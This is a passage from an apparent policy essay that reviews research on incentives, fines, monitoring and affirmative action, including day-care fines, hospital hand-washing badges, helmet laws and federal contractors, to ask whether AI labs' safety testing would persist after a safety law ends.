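Without an incentive, the amount of testing she does reveals her concern exactly. With one, observers see only the combined result of her concern and her interest in the incentive. In the simplest version of the model, in which concern and greed are unrelated, the weight observers give to her testing as evidence of concern is

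1 / (1 + y²·σ_y²/σ_a²)

where σ_a and σ_y measure how much people differ in concern and in greed. If people differ equally in both, the weight is 1 with no incentive, 1/2 when y is 1, and 1/5 when y is 2. A stronger incentive therefore adds to her direct reasons for testing and subtracts from the credit. If people care enough about credit, there is a range of incentives over which raising the incentive reduces the total amount of good done.

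Bénabou and Tirole point to a study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson that invited 238 people to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, but only 30% agreed when offered about $7. When they could give the money to a cancer charity, 53% agreed. Men's rates varied less (28%, 37% and 33%). Bénabou and Tirole attribute the difference to women caring more about seeming compassionate. That is plausible, but the study measured only whether people agreed to donate, not their motives. The model can also apply when nobody is watching. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so an engineer who has run safety tests for years because the law required it may no longer see the testing as evidence of her own principles.

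### Experiments on payment and praise

Psychologists have tested the third premise mostly with rewards. In a typical experiment, some participants receive a reward for an enjoyable task, such as a puzzle, and others do the same task without one. The experimenters then end the reward and watch who continues when free to do something else. Deci and colleagues combined 128 such experiments from 1971 to 1996. They measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). A negative number means the reward weakened motivation.

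| Reward | Effect on later behaviour | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Unexpected payment or prize | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Payment for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Payment for finishing | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Payment for doing well | −0.28 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Rewards did the most damage (−0.88) in six studies that paid people for performance and gave some of them less than the full amount. In the direct comparison of tasks, the effect was −0.68 for interesting tasks and a non-significant 0.18 for dull ones. The three psychologists first published the analysis in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), where the effect of rewards for finishing a task was slightly smaller, at −0.36.

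Effects on behaviour were much larger than effects on what people said, so a lab that surveyed its staff might find their interest in safety unchanged even though they had stopped doing safety work that wasn't required. Another possible explanation is that the participants still liked the puzzles but had come to expect payment for solving them. That would be more a change in expectations than a loss of motivation, but a similar change in a lab could still reduce voluntary testing after a rule ended.

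Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a different conclusion in 1994, from about 100 studies. They found no overall harm from rewards and told teachers they had no reason to resist using them. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) replied to several critics that the only negative effect arises in a narrow, easily avoided set of circumstances. Deci and colleagues objected that the 1994 analysis had lumped dull tasks together with interesting ones, used unsuitable comparison groups and discarded about a fifth of the results as outliers, while their own analysis discarded about 4%. The 1994 analysis had also included measurements taken while people could still earn the reward. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) answered a further critique by Cameron.

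The dispute over when to measure behavior matters most for rules that have been lifted. Deci and colleagues counted only what people did after the reward had ended, so their analysis is the better guide here. But the two sides disagree less about labs than about schools, and both accept that praise is usually harmless and that some rewards do damage.

### The presence of an incentive and its size

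Bowles and Polanía-Reyes extended the inquiry to games in which one person's choice affects what others earn. They reviewed fifty experiments, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Their model separates the effect of having any incentive at all from the effect of making it larger:

concern under an incentive = λ₀ × (1 + λ_c + λ_m × s)

Here λ₀ is how much a person cares when there is no incentive, and s is the size of the incentive. λ_c is the categorical effect, the change that any incentive causes, whatever its size. λ_m is the marginal effect, the further change with each increase in s. Negative values of λ_c or λ_m mean crowding out, and positive values mean crowding in.

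An experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala shows both effects. It let 192 German students contribute to a common fund, and in some groups the largest contributor won a bonus.

| Bonus | A purely selfish person would give | Students gave on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| Low | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| High | 50 | 53 | 3 |

Contributions rose with the bonus, so an organiser looking only at totals would have called the scheme a success. But the amount that students gave beyond their own interest fell by three-quarters. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that having any bonus at all removed 21% of this generosity, and that each increase in its size then raised contributions by 26% less than it should have. A safety law could similarly increase testing while it was in force but reduce voluntary effort, and that loss would become visible only after the law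 was lifted.

If having any penalty at all reduces motivation more than the size of the penalty does, a small penalty is the worst choice, because it does most of the damage to motivation and deters little. New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any lab it covers. By that measure the penalty is weak, although a public finding that a lab broke the law could cost the lab far more.

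A small fine can also strengthen motivation. Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran a game with Colombian villagers who depended on shared natural resources. Without a fine, they took 44% less of the game's resource than selfish players would have. Under a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players facing the same fine would have, so the fine seems to have increased their restraint by more than the financial incentive alone would explain. Raising the fine made almost no further difference. Cárdenas thinks the fine served mainly to remind villagers that the resource belonged to everyone.

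This kind of crowding in appears in about three in ten of the fifty experiments. Among explanations for crowding out, a change in how people framed the decision fits about half the experiments, bad news about whoever set the incentive fits 29%, and loss of autonomy fits 25%, with some experiments fitting more than one. These proportions don't measure how common crowding out is in ordinary workplaces because, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge, the games all involve sharing or cooperation, where people have generous motives to lose.

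### Whether the damage outlasts the rule

The fourth premise has the least support. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish incentives that change how people see a situation from incentives that change what they come to value. For example, the two economists eat more pasta now that they live in Italy, and what they eat after moving home would show whether their tastes had changed or they had only been fitting in. Under this distinction, loss of autonomy, a business frame and distrust all affect how people see the situation, so their effects should fade once the control ends.

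The lasting damage comes from what people learn about their colleagues. People tend to adopt attitudes they believe are common. An incentive makes good deeds look self-interested, so people underestimate how many of their colleagues care, and newcomers come to believe the same. Labs may be vulnerable to this if they hire many people while a law is in force, because the recruits will never have seen anyone at the lab test a model without being legally required to. But only 18% of the fifty experiments fit this explanation, and an hour-long experiment is too short to observe the effect properly.

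Deci and colleagues checked how long the effects of rewards lasted. In experiments with children, they compared measurements taken immediately after the reward ended, a few days later and at least a week later. The effect was between −0.40 and −0.53 in all three groups and was, if anything, strongest after a week. This is good evidence that the damage can last for a while, at least in children, but a week is very short compared with the years a safety law might be in force.

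A practice can also fall below its old level even when nobody's concern has changed. Suppose a check takes an engineer 5 units of effort, and she runs it only if her concern, the credit she gets and the sanction she avoids add up to more than 5.

| Stage | Concern | Credit | Sanction | Total | Runs the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Under the rule | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
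| After, if credit returns | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| After, if credit does not return | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |

The rule did not change what this engineer did while it was in force, because she was already running the check. In a hypothetical lab of ten engineers, six are like her and the other four have a concern of 2.5. Those four skip the check before the rule (2.5 + 2 = 4.5) and run it under the rule (2.5 + 3 = 5.5), so testing rises from 60% to 100%. If credit returns after the rule is lifted, testing falls back to 60% and the persistence share is 0. If credit does not return, testing stops and the share is (0 − 60)/(100 − 60), or −1.5.

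In the 2006 model, credit returns immediately because observers know that the incentive has gone. Real colleagues may assume that someone who runs the check is still following an old checklist, or may have joined too recently to know that the check was ever voluntary. Credit is also lowest when both choices are common, as in Bénabou and Tirole's *Laws and Norms*, and this might happen if some labs cut back after a repeal and others carried on. A manager could restore some of the credit with little effort by telling colleagues who still runs the check and that no law requires it.

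The engineer would also stop if credit returned in full but her concern had fallen from 4 to 3, because the total would then be exactly 5. A small loss of motivation can end a practice when the person was already close to giving it up.

### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

Outside control may also reduce honesty by changing whom other people deal with. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied a game in which one player decides whether to offer a contract and a second decides whether to honour it. Each player got 50 cents if no contract was offered and $1.50 if one was offered and honoured. If the second player broke the contract, a random draw decided whether the courts enforced it. With enforcement, the first player got $1.50 and the second $1.20; without it, the first got 20 cents and the second $2.50.

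When enforcement is very likely, even a selfish second player earns more by honouring the contract. When it is very unlikely, breaking the contract pays, so a first player should make an offer only to someone who seems trustworthy. Honest people then get more contracts and earn more. With even odds of enforcement, a first player can expect 85 cents from a broken contract, which is still better than 50 cents from no contract. First players therefore stop caring whom they deal with, and a cheat can expect $1.85 while an honest partner gets $1.50. Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt whatever attitudes pay, so they predict that medium enforcement will crowd out honesty and that weak enforcement will crowd it in.

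The experiment tested this on 154 students over nine rounds. Enforcement was weak (a 10% chance), medium (50%) or strong (90%) for three rounds and then weak for everyone, so it dropped suddenly for students who had started with medium or strong enforcement. The table combines the five sessions in which players changed partners each round.

| Enforcement in rounds 1–3 | Contracts honoured, rounds 1–3 | Round 4, after the switch to weak | Round 9 |
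|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21 of 41 | 8 of 13 | 10 of 12 |
| Medium | 25 of 78 | 2 of 7 | 8 of 12 |
| Strong | 36 of 42 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 10 |

When strong enforcement ended, the share of contracts honoured fell from 86% to 22% in a single round, then recovered to 80% by the end. After medium enforcement, the share reached 75% by round 7 but ended at 67%. First players had also become wary. They had offered 78 of a possible 84 contracts under medium enforcement but only 12 of 28 in the final round, so many worthwhile exchanges never took place.

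Once Bohnet and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, only the history of enforcement still predicted whether second players honoured contracts. Second players weren't honouring contracts just to build a reputation, since the rate peaked at 77% across all groups in the last round, when reputation no longer mattered. The counts are small, though, and the strong-enforcement figures come from a single session of 14 pairs.

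Without a safety law, a cautious customer such as a hospital or bank asks to see test results before choosing an AI lab's model, which rewards labs that test. A law with patchy enforcement could persuade customers that someone else is checking, so careless labs would lose less business. If the law then ended, customers would need time to start asking again, and labs would test less in the meantime even if every engineer cared as much about safety as before.

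*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) treats law and trust as complements, each making the other more useful, rather than competitors. It defines trust as a belief that others are trustworthy, whereas Bohnet and colleagues were explaining whether people become trustworthy, so they could both be right.

### From small tasks to professional duties

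In most of these studies, researchers offered students or children small sums for tasks they would never do again. A safety researcher has years of training and a professional reputation to protect, and skipping a test could contribute to deaths. Her concern for safety is probably harder to weaken than an interest in puzzles. But a law may govern her work for years, so any damage to that concern would have far longer to build up.

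Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention two cases closer to professional life. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days a year. The number of firefighters calling in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year the firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. They had a strong safety ethic, but they were also angry with their employer, and the cancelled bonuses make it impossible to isolate the effect of the limit. In Norway, fines meant to shorten hospital stays lengthened them, while a policy in England greatly reduced stays by appealing to hospital managers' pride and shame.

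During the pandemic, Katrin Schmelz (2021) surveyed people in Germany and found that they were less willing to comply with several measures, including vaccination, if the government enforced them than if they were voluntary. The drop was smaller among people who trusted the government. The survey measured only stated intentions, but these concerned a serious duty to others. The results suggest that AI researchers who respect the regulator would lose less of their motivation than those who don't.

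How managers apply a control may matter as much as the control itself. In five of the studies that Deci and colleagues examined, experimenters used praise either to inform people or to pressure them to perform. Informative praise raised later motivation (an effect size of 0.66), and controlling praise lowered it (an effect size of −0.44). A lab could apply the same legally required test either way. One manager might ask only whether the form is complete, while another shows the team the results and asks what the test missed.

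## What people did when rules, fines and monitoring were removed

An hour-long laboratory experiment is too short to settle whether the harm a rule does continues after the rule is removed. A few researchers have instead observed people for weeks or years, before, during and after a control. In the best known of these studies, people behaved worse when the rule was introduced and did not improve after it was removed.

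### Late parents in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract set no penalty for this. For four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The fine was low, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking fine was 75. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted late arrivals for another four weeks.

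| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four other centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine, from an average of 8.0 to 16.4, and averaged 18.7 after it was removed. The persistence share is (18.7 − 8.0)/(16.4 − 8.0), or about 1.3. Because the fine backfired, the share measures how much of the harm remained. This figure is a little too high, because parents took several weeks to react to the fine and those weeks lower the average for the fine period. From the ninth week on, the fined centres averaged about 18.5 late arrivals, which gives a share of 1.0, so removing the fine left lateness about where it was.

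The usual explanation is crowding out. Parents had felt bad about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini offer this explanation themselves but admit that it doesn't easily explain the last four weeks, after the fine was removed, when the guilt should have returned. To explain why it didn't, they have to suppose a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They also doubt that parents just needed more time to readjust, since they had doubled their lateness within two or three weeks of the fine's introduction.

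Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation doesn't require parents' consciences to change. Suppose some owners are severe and would expel the child of a parent who is late too often, while others are mild and would never do more than charge a small fine. Parents can't tell which kind of owner they have, so they limit their lateness to be safe. An owner who introduces a small fine shows that she is mild. Being late is worth more to parents than the fine costs them, so they now come as late as they like. They continue to do so after she drops the fine, because they still know she is mild. This fits what happened before, during and after the fine, although the owners in Haifa had not chosen the fine themselves. Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that one late parent makes a teacher stay behind, while a fifth adds almost nothing to her wait, so lateness may sustain itself once enough parents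 are late. They concluded that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

Which account is right matters in practice for AI labs. After a repeal, a manager can still appeal to an engineer's conscience, but nobody can make a company forget what it has learned about a regulator. Before a law exists, a lab has to guess how the government would respond if it released a dangerous model. After a few years of small fines, it would expect a mild response. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 makes that conclusion harder to reach, since labs have now seen the government go much further than a fine.

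### Repeating the day-care study

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) reported a repeat of the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. This time the managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein call them and ask about the study. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine and stayed flat in the other four. In the three weeks after the fine ended, lateness in those six centres was higher than under the fine, and unlike in the first study, the difference was statistically significant.

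The researchers had also recorded each family's lateness separately. It increased most among the families that had been late most often before the fine. If the fine had worked by weakening parents' consciences, one would expect the most scrupulous parents to change most. Instead, it seems to have encouraged parents who were already testing the limits, though frequent latecomers may also just have had more occasions to be late, so the evidence isn't decisive. The second study makes it much less likely that the first was a fluke. But it had the same two authors, the same small fine and the same kind of centre, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is elsewhere.

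Researchers later presented the day-care problem to people online as a hypothetical scenario and got the opposite result. Respondents said they would be late less often under a fine and expected other parents to do the same. Once the fine in the scenario ended, they went back to their original answers, a persistence share of about 0. A parallel scenario about declaring income for tax gave the same result, and the researchers found very little sign that fines had displaced anyone's sense of duty.

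These answers are predictions, and a parent may not foresee that a small fine will make her feel free to be late. The answers don't overturn what the economists observed in Haifa, but they make it unwise to treat Haifa as the normal case. The economists never claimed that fines always backfire, and they expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

### Trust after a sanction ends

The Haifa parents may have learned something about the owner, but people under a sanction can also draw conclusions about each other. *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder et al., 2006) reports three experiments that found this in social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by holding back but everyone loses if all do. Some participants began with a sanction on holding back that was later removed, while others never had one.

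People who had been subject to the sanction trusted their group members less after it was removed than people who had never faced one. They had come to doubt that the others would cooperate voluntarily. Where trust was high at the start, the sanction also reduced later cooperation. The comparison with people who never faced a sanction makes this result persuasive. It also fits Galbiati and colleagues' finding that people learn little about a partner's motives from cooperation under threat of a fine. If the result carries over to AI labs, colleagues who trust each other have more to lose from temporary regulation than rival labs that never trusted each other.

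*The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) found that participants were reluctant to introduce a sanction unless they had heard that their group was doing badly. Participants who already had a sanction wanted to keep it whatever they heard, and they were more pessimistic about the group's prospects. Mulder and colleagues conclude that a sanction can create the need for itself. Similarly, some lab staff might oppose the repeal of a safety law because they no longer believe that other labs would behave well without it.

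### Hand washing after the badges came off

Hospital staff resemble AI engineers more closely than parents or experimental volunteers do. They are trained professionals, and somebody else may die if they skip a dull precaution because they are busy. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) analysed data from 71 units in 42 hospitals that had given their caregivers radio badges. The system recorded whether each wearer used a soap or sanitiser dispenser when hygiene rules called for it, covering more than 20 million such occasions over three and a half years. Hospitals switched the system on at different dates, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends.

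According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, dispenser use jumped from 28.4 to 46 times a day when caregivers began wearing monitoring badges, while caregivers without a badge didn't change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then fell, returning to its first-month level after three years. In the journal version of the paper, Staats and colleagues add that units with better hand washing beforehand gained more from monitoring, so the badges seem to have reinforced an existing norm more than they made up for a missing one.

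Nine units then stopped monitoring individuals, though RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports that twelve units in nine hospitals did so, typically after a year, when the money tended to run out. Some of these units kept the counters in their dispensers running, so the researchers could see what happened next. In hospitals that stopped, RFID Journal reports, staff washed their hands on about 46% of occasions before monitoring, 55% during it and 44% afterwards. The persistence share is (44 − 46)/(55 − 46), or about −0.2.

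The researchers had partly expected this from the literature on crowding out. One of them, Hengchen Dai, suggested in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that fear of punishment may have replaced caregivers' own motivation, leaving them with neither once the badges were gone. But Dai also said, "We do not have the data to get into the underlying psychology".

That caution is justified, because the average across nine units could easily have dropped two percentage points without any loss of motivation. If eight units had returned exactly to their old level and the ninth had fallen 18 points below it, the average would be two points lower because of a problem in one unit. Results did vary that much, and hand washing at one hospital fell by 75.6% from its peak.

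The hospitals that stopped monitoring were also not chosen at random. If they stopped because their budgets had run out, they may also have been short of nurses, and tired staff wash their hands less. In earlier research by the same team, hand washing fell from 43% at the start of a twelve-hour shift to 35% at the end, four times the drop in question. The "before" figure is also uncertain because it comes from the few weeks before the badges went live, when caregivers may have noticed the new equipment and washed their hands more than usual.

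Even if the drop was real, staff may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hygiene, a possibility RFID Journal also mentions. If so, a hospital could counter that belief by explaining that it had run out of money and still expected staff to clean their hands.

UCLA Anderson Review reports a larger fall in the units that stopped, from 35 dispenser uses a day to 28.4, a 19% drop that would be harder to attribute to chance. But the article also gives 28.4 as the starting level for the whole sample, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Even if the larger fall is real, it would not rule out the other explanations.

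The evidence that hand-washing lost its whole gain after monitoring ended is much stronger than the evidence that it fell below its starting point, and the loss of the gain matters more for labs. A caregiver can have up to 100 occasions to wash their hands in one shift, so a year of monitoring meant thousands of repetitions in the same rooms and at the same dispensers. If habits ever form this way, one should have formed under those conditions, but the improvement didn't last. An engineer who runs a safety test a few times a year has far less chance to form a habit.

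### Helmets after the helmet laws

American motorcycle helmet laws provide a much longer test. In 1967 the federal government told states to require helmets for all riders or lose part of their highway money. No state had a helmet law before 1966, but by 1975, 47 of them required every rider to wear one. Congress then abolished the penalty, and by 1980 only 19 states still had such a law. The persistence share after five years, counting laws instead of riders, was 19/47, or 0.4. Legislatures could have kept these laws by doing nothing, yet more than half of the states repealed them.

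Riders' behaviour changed faster. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) used roadside counts to assess two later repeals for the federal road-safety agency. Claims Journal's *Michigan Helmet Use Falls After Law Change* (2013) gives similar counts for Michigan. Arkansas and Michigan had required helmets for so long that there is no useful figure for helmet use before their laws, so the table uses the range that earlier studies found in states with no law or a law covering only some riders.

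| State | Full law ended | Helmet use without a full law | Under the full law | After it ended | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | August 1997 | 42–59% (other states) | 97% | 52% (May 1998) | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Texas | September 1997 | under 50% (1989) | 97% | 66% (May 1998) | at least 0.3 |
| Michigan | April 2012 | 42–59% (other states) | 99% | 73% (summer 2013) | 0.3 to 0.5 |

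The most striking case is Arkansas, where the helmet law had covered every rider for more than twenty years, long enough for many never to have ridden there legally without a helmet. Nine months after the repeal, helmet use had fallen to the normal range for states that don't require every rider to wear one. The final count covered only 122 riders, so it could be off by several percentage points, but helmet use also fell in other states. In Kentucky and Louisiana, which repealed their laws in 1998 and 1999, it fell from nearly 100% to the 50% range, according to the US government listing *motor safety*.

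The higher shares for Texas and Michigan probably overstate voluntary helmet use. Both states still required helmets for riders under 21, and Texas also required them for adults who had neither taken a training course nor bought $10,000 of medical insurance, so some of the remaining use was still legally required. Helmet use in Texas was also still falling when the researchers counted it, from 77% three months after the repeal to 66% after eight. Among injured riders, who appear in police records all year round, it fell from over 90% to 69% in the last four months of 1997 and then to 57%, where it stayed throughout 1998. For Michigan, Michigan Medicine's *Study* found a 24% drop in helmet use among riders in crashes, close to the drop in the roadside counts.

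In the Texas records, helmet use also fell among injured riders under 21, whom the law still covered, from roughly 85% to 64%. Perhaps the police couldn't tell a 20-year-old from a 22-year-old at a distance, or perhaps young riders copied older ones. Similar effects could occur in AI, so if legislators narrowed a safety law to fewer companies, practices might loosen even at the companies it still covered.

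These riders were putting themselves at risk, and riding without a helmet was as dangerous after the repeal as before. Deaths among motorcycle operators in Texas rose from 101 in 1996 to 132 in 1998. A lab that drops a safety test mostly endangers other people, so in this respect it has even less reason than a rider to keep taking precautions. However, helmet laws had been controversial from the start, and many riders had presumably never accepted them. People who do safety testing are less likely to resent it in that way.

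### Electricity use in Brazil after rationing

The strongest evidence that a temporary rule can change behaviour permanently comes from Brazil, where the government rationed household electricity for nine months in 2001. Regions applied the programme differently, and *Essays in applied economics* (da Costa, 2013) used those differences to estimate the short-run and long-run effects of rationing. Ten years later, households were still using 14% less electricity because of it. The persistence share would be 0.7 if rationing had cut their use by 20% while it lasted, or 0.56 if it had cut it by 25%. Electricity use can diverge between regions over ten years for other reasons, so the estimate is less certain than a roadside count, but it is still much stronger evidence of lasting change than anything in the helmet or hospital data.

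Judging by da Costa's household records of appliances and habits, the saving came mainly from changes in how people used electricity. New technology, such as an efficient refrigerator that goes on saving power without further thought from the family, played a smaller part.

### One-time and recurring costs

One plausible rule of thumb is that one-time changes and new equipment outlast a law, while acts that take effort each time fade. Hand washing and helmet use both take repeated effort. A nurse loses a few seconds on every visit to a patient, and a rider has to put the helmet on for every trip. Although the effort is tiny, much or all of the gain disappeared within a year or so.

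New equipment preserves a practice only when it works without anyone having to remember to use it, as an efficient refrigerator does. The hospitals that stopped monitoring still had dispensers on the walls. Most of the people who rode without a helmet in Arkansas after the rule was lifted must already have owned one, since 97% of riders had been wearing one. The practice didn't last in either case because people still had to use the equipment each time.

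The Brazilian result is an exception to the rule in the opposite direction, since the savings there depended largely on daily behaviour. The difference is that switching off a light, though a nuisance, lowers the person's own bill, whereas a nurse who washes her hands gains only a clear conscience. Some changes may also keep saving power after a single decision, such as unplugging a spare freezer. And rationing may have shown people that they could live comfortably on less electricity, which they had no reason to find out before. A better version of the rule would be that a practice lasts if going back would leave the person worse off than carrying on.

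Even this version of the rule can't account for Haifa, where lateness rose when it became more expensive. It also comes from only a handful of cases, and it is easy to fit a rule to so few after seeing the results. It does agree with the fines experiment by Galbiati and colleagues, in which cooperation was costly each time and only about a tenth of the fine's effect survived.

By this standard, a lab's security measures are the most likely to last. The lab spends most of the money for access controls on its model weights when it installs them, and they also protect it from theft by rivals. Tests that also catch ordinary faults that annoy customers should last for the same reason as the lower electricity use in Brazil. Tests for rare catastrophic abilities are more like hand washing, because each new model requires more computing time and staff, and perhaps a delay to the launch, and success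 means that nothing happens. Already having the test software is only a limited help, since a lab can ignore it as easily as people ignore a dispenser on a wall, and someone has to keep updating it as models improve. Outside audits cost money every year. Publishing test results and reporting incidents are probably the least likely to last, because each report takes work and may embarrass the lab, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

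## Why organisations keep practices after enforcement ends

Many practices in a large firm continue until somebody with authority stops them, unlike hand-washing, which a nurse decides on at every bedside. Stopping can be unattractive even if nobody at the firm believes in the practice. The firm may already have paid for the methods. Some staff may owe their jobs to the practice and defend it. Contracts with customers or insurers may refer to it, and the firm's lawyers may worry that a court or a later government will ask why it stopped.

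Money already spent matters because it changes the comparison the firm has to make. Suppose a practice costs F to set up and c a year to run, and brings the firm benefits worth b a year. If the firm could earn a yearly return of r on its money elsewhere, it will adopt the practice voluntarily only if

b − c > r × F

Once a rule has forced the firm to spend F, it can't get that money back, so it will keep the practice after the rule is lifted as long as b is greater than c. A temporary rule therefore creates a lasting practice whenever b lies between c and c + r × F.

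Suppose a set of safety tests costs $10 million to build and $2 million a year to run, and saves a lab $2.5 million a year by catching faults. If the lab could earn 10% elsewhere, it wouldn't build the tests voluntarily, because they would return only $0.5 million a year, or 5%. But if regulation had already made the lab build them, it would keep them after a repeal, because the $10 million would already be spent and dropping the tests would forfeit $0.5 million a year. If new models made half the tests obsolete every year, however, replacing them would cost another $5 million annually, and the lab would stop maintaining them.

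### Employers that gained and lost federal contracts

The most detailed evidence on firms comes from US affirmative action rules. In September 1965, President Lyndon Johnson issued Executive Order 11246, which required firms with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" against discrimination in employment. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to write a plan for each workplace every year. The plan compared the workforce with the qualified people available locally, and set goals and timetables wherever minorities or women were underrepresented. Contractors also had to post notices, inform their unions and open their records to the Labor Department, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). California's SB 53 lets each lab set its own commitments, much as contractors wrote their own plans.

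Firms came under the order when they won a government contract and left it when they no longer had one, so the rule kept ending for some employers while others stayed under it. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used this turnover to compare 161,703 workplaces that never came under the order with 36,030 whose firms became contractors and later stopped. The data came from larger employers' annual reports on the race of their staff from 1978 to 2004.

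Before firms got their first contract, the Black share of their employees moved in step with the comparison group's. Five years after the first contract, it had risen from an average of about 14%, by 0.8 percentage points more than the comparison group's. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the firms stopped being contractors.

The persistence share of 2 that those figures seem to give would be misleading. Only about 35% of the workplaces were still under the order a year after joining it, so the first 0.8 points already include much growth that happened after the order stopped applying. The makeup of a workforce also changes slowly. If 14% of a firm's staff are Black and it changes its methods so that 17% of new recruits are, the share among all staff will climb towards 17% for years without further effort.

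The growth rate is a better measure of what firms were doing. It was roughly zero before the workplaces came under the order, about 0.32 points a year just before they left it, and 0.17 afterwards. That gives a persistence share of about 0.5, which may be too low because growth slows anyway as the workforce catches up with the new hiring rate. In a smaller group of 2,530 workplaces that Miller could observe in every year around the change, growth didn't slow, though that estimate is much less precise.

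A firm's share of Black employees didn't predict whether it became a contractor, so any firms that kept going because they thought a larger share would help them win another contract were mistaken. If firms had instead kept their methods running to avoid the cost of restarting them, those with the best prospects of a new contract should have persisted most, but firms that later won one persisted no more than firms that didn't. This is encouraging for safety laws because it suggests that a practice can last even if firms don't expect the rule to return.

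Miller thinks better hiring methods are part of the explanation. An employer who finds it hard to judge Black applicants may rely on assumptions about the group and turn down good candidates. The order gave such employers a reason to hire personnel specialists, develop job tests, and build links with schools and employment agencies. These methods helped firms find good employees, so firms had little reason to drop them afterwards. The evidence for this account is only suggestive. In *Affirmative Action, On and Off*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Carmody (2017) mentions that large employers both screen applicants more thoroughly and employ a larger share of Black workers, but they also differ from small employers in many other ways. Managers may also have changed their minds about Black workers after employing more of them, which would be closer to internalisation.

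The result also depends on the choice of comparison group. A 2016 study by the economist Fidan Ana Kurtulus found that the order raised the Black share by less than 0.1 points, and that the effect vanished within four years. Kurtulus compared current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors. If former contractors keep hiring more Black workers, they raise the comparison group's average and hide the rule's effect. Comparing labs under a safety law with labs recently released from one would be the same mistake.

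### Police departments and later contractors

Police departments also kept their gains in Black employment after court-imposed affirmative action ended, but made further gains more slowly. Miller and Segal (2008), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, followed 479 large state and local police agencies from 1973 to 2005. Courts imposed affirmative action plans on 117 of them after discrimination suits, and 67 of those plans ended during the period. The plans raised Black employment by 4.5 percentage points in the lower ranks and 6.2 points in the higher ranks, beyond the national trend.

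The researchers found no erosion of these gains in the fifteen years after a plan ended, compared with police departments that had never been sued. But growth slowed almost immediately compared with departments whose plans continued, although the two groups had grown at similar rates until then. A department could show much of this pattern even if it had stopped trying, because officers hired under a plan may stay for decades. Similarly, if a lab's safety team is the same size a year after a repeal, that may only mean that nobody has left yet.

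Departments may differ from private contractors partly because some courts ordered them to hire in fixed proportions. Alabama's state police, for example, had to hire or promote one Black officer for every white one. A quota changes whom a department hires without necessarily improving how it chooses, so the department may have fewer new methods worth keeping when the quota ends.

The contractor order itself may have stopped having any effect by this century. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, linked employment records from 19 states to data on contracts and audits, mainly for 2001 to 2014. Becoming a contractor had no significant effect on the share of minority workers a firm employed or hired. Having to write a plan had no significant effect either, which they tested by comparing contracts just above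 and below the $50,000 threshold for this requirement. Audits also made no measurable difference.

Amano-Patiño and colleagues blame weak enforcement, since the agency responsible lost 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010 and audited only about 1% of contractors a year. Firms without contracts might also have adopted the same hiring methods by then, leaving the order with little to add. But the researchers found no effect even among firms that employed far fewer minority workers than their local labour market would predict, where the order could still have made a difference. Their October 2022 draft is marked as not reflecting the current state of the project, so the details may have changed. If the main finding holds, the order had stopped changing firms long before it was revoked, and contractors had no recent gains to preserve.

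### How personnel specialists outlasted the cuts of the 1980s

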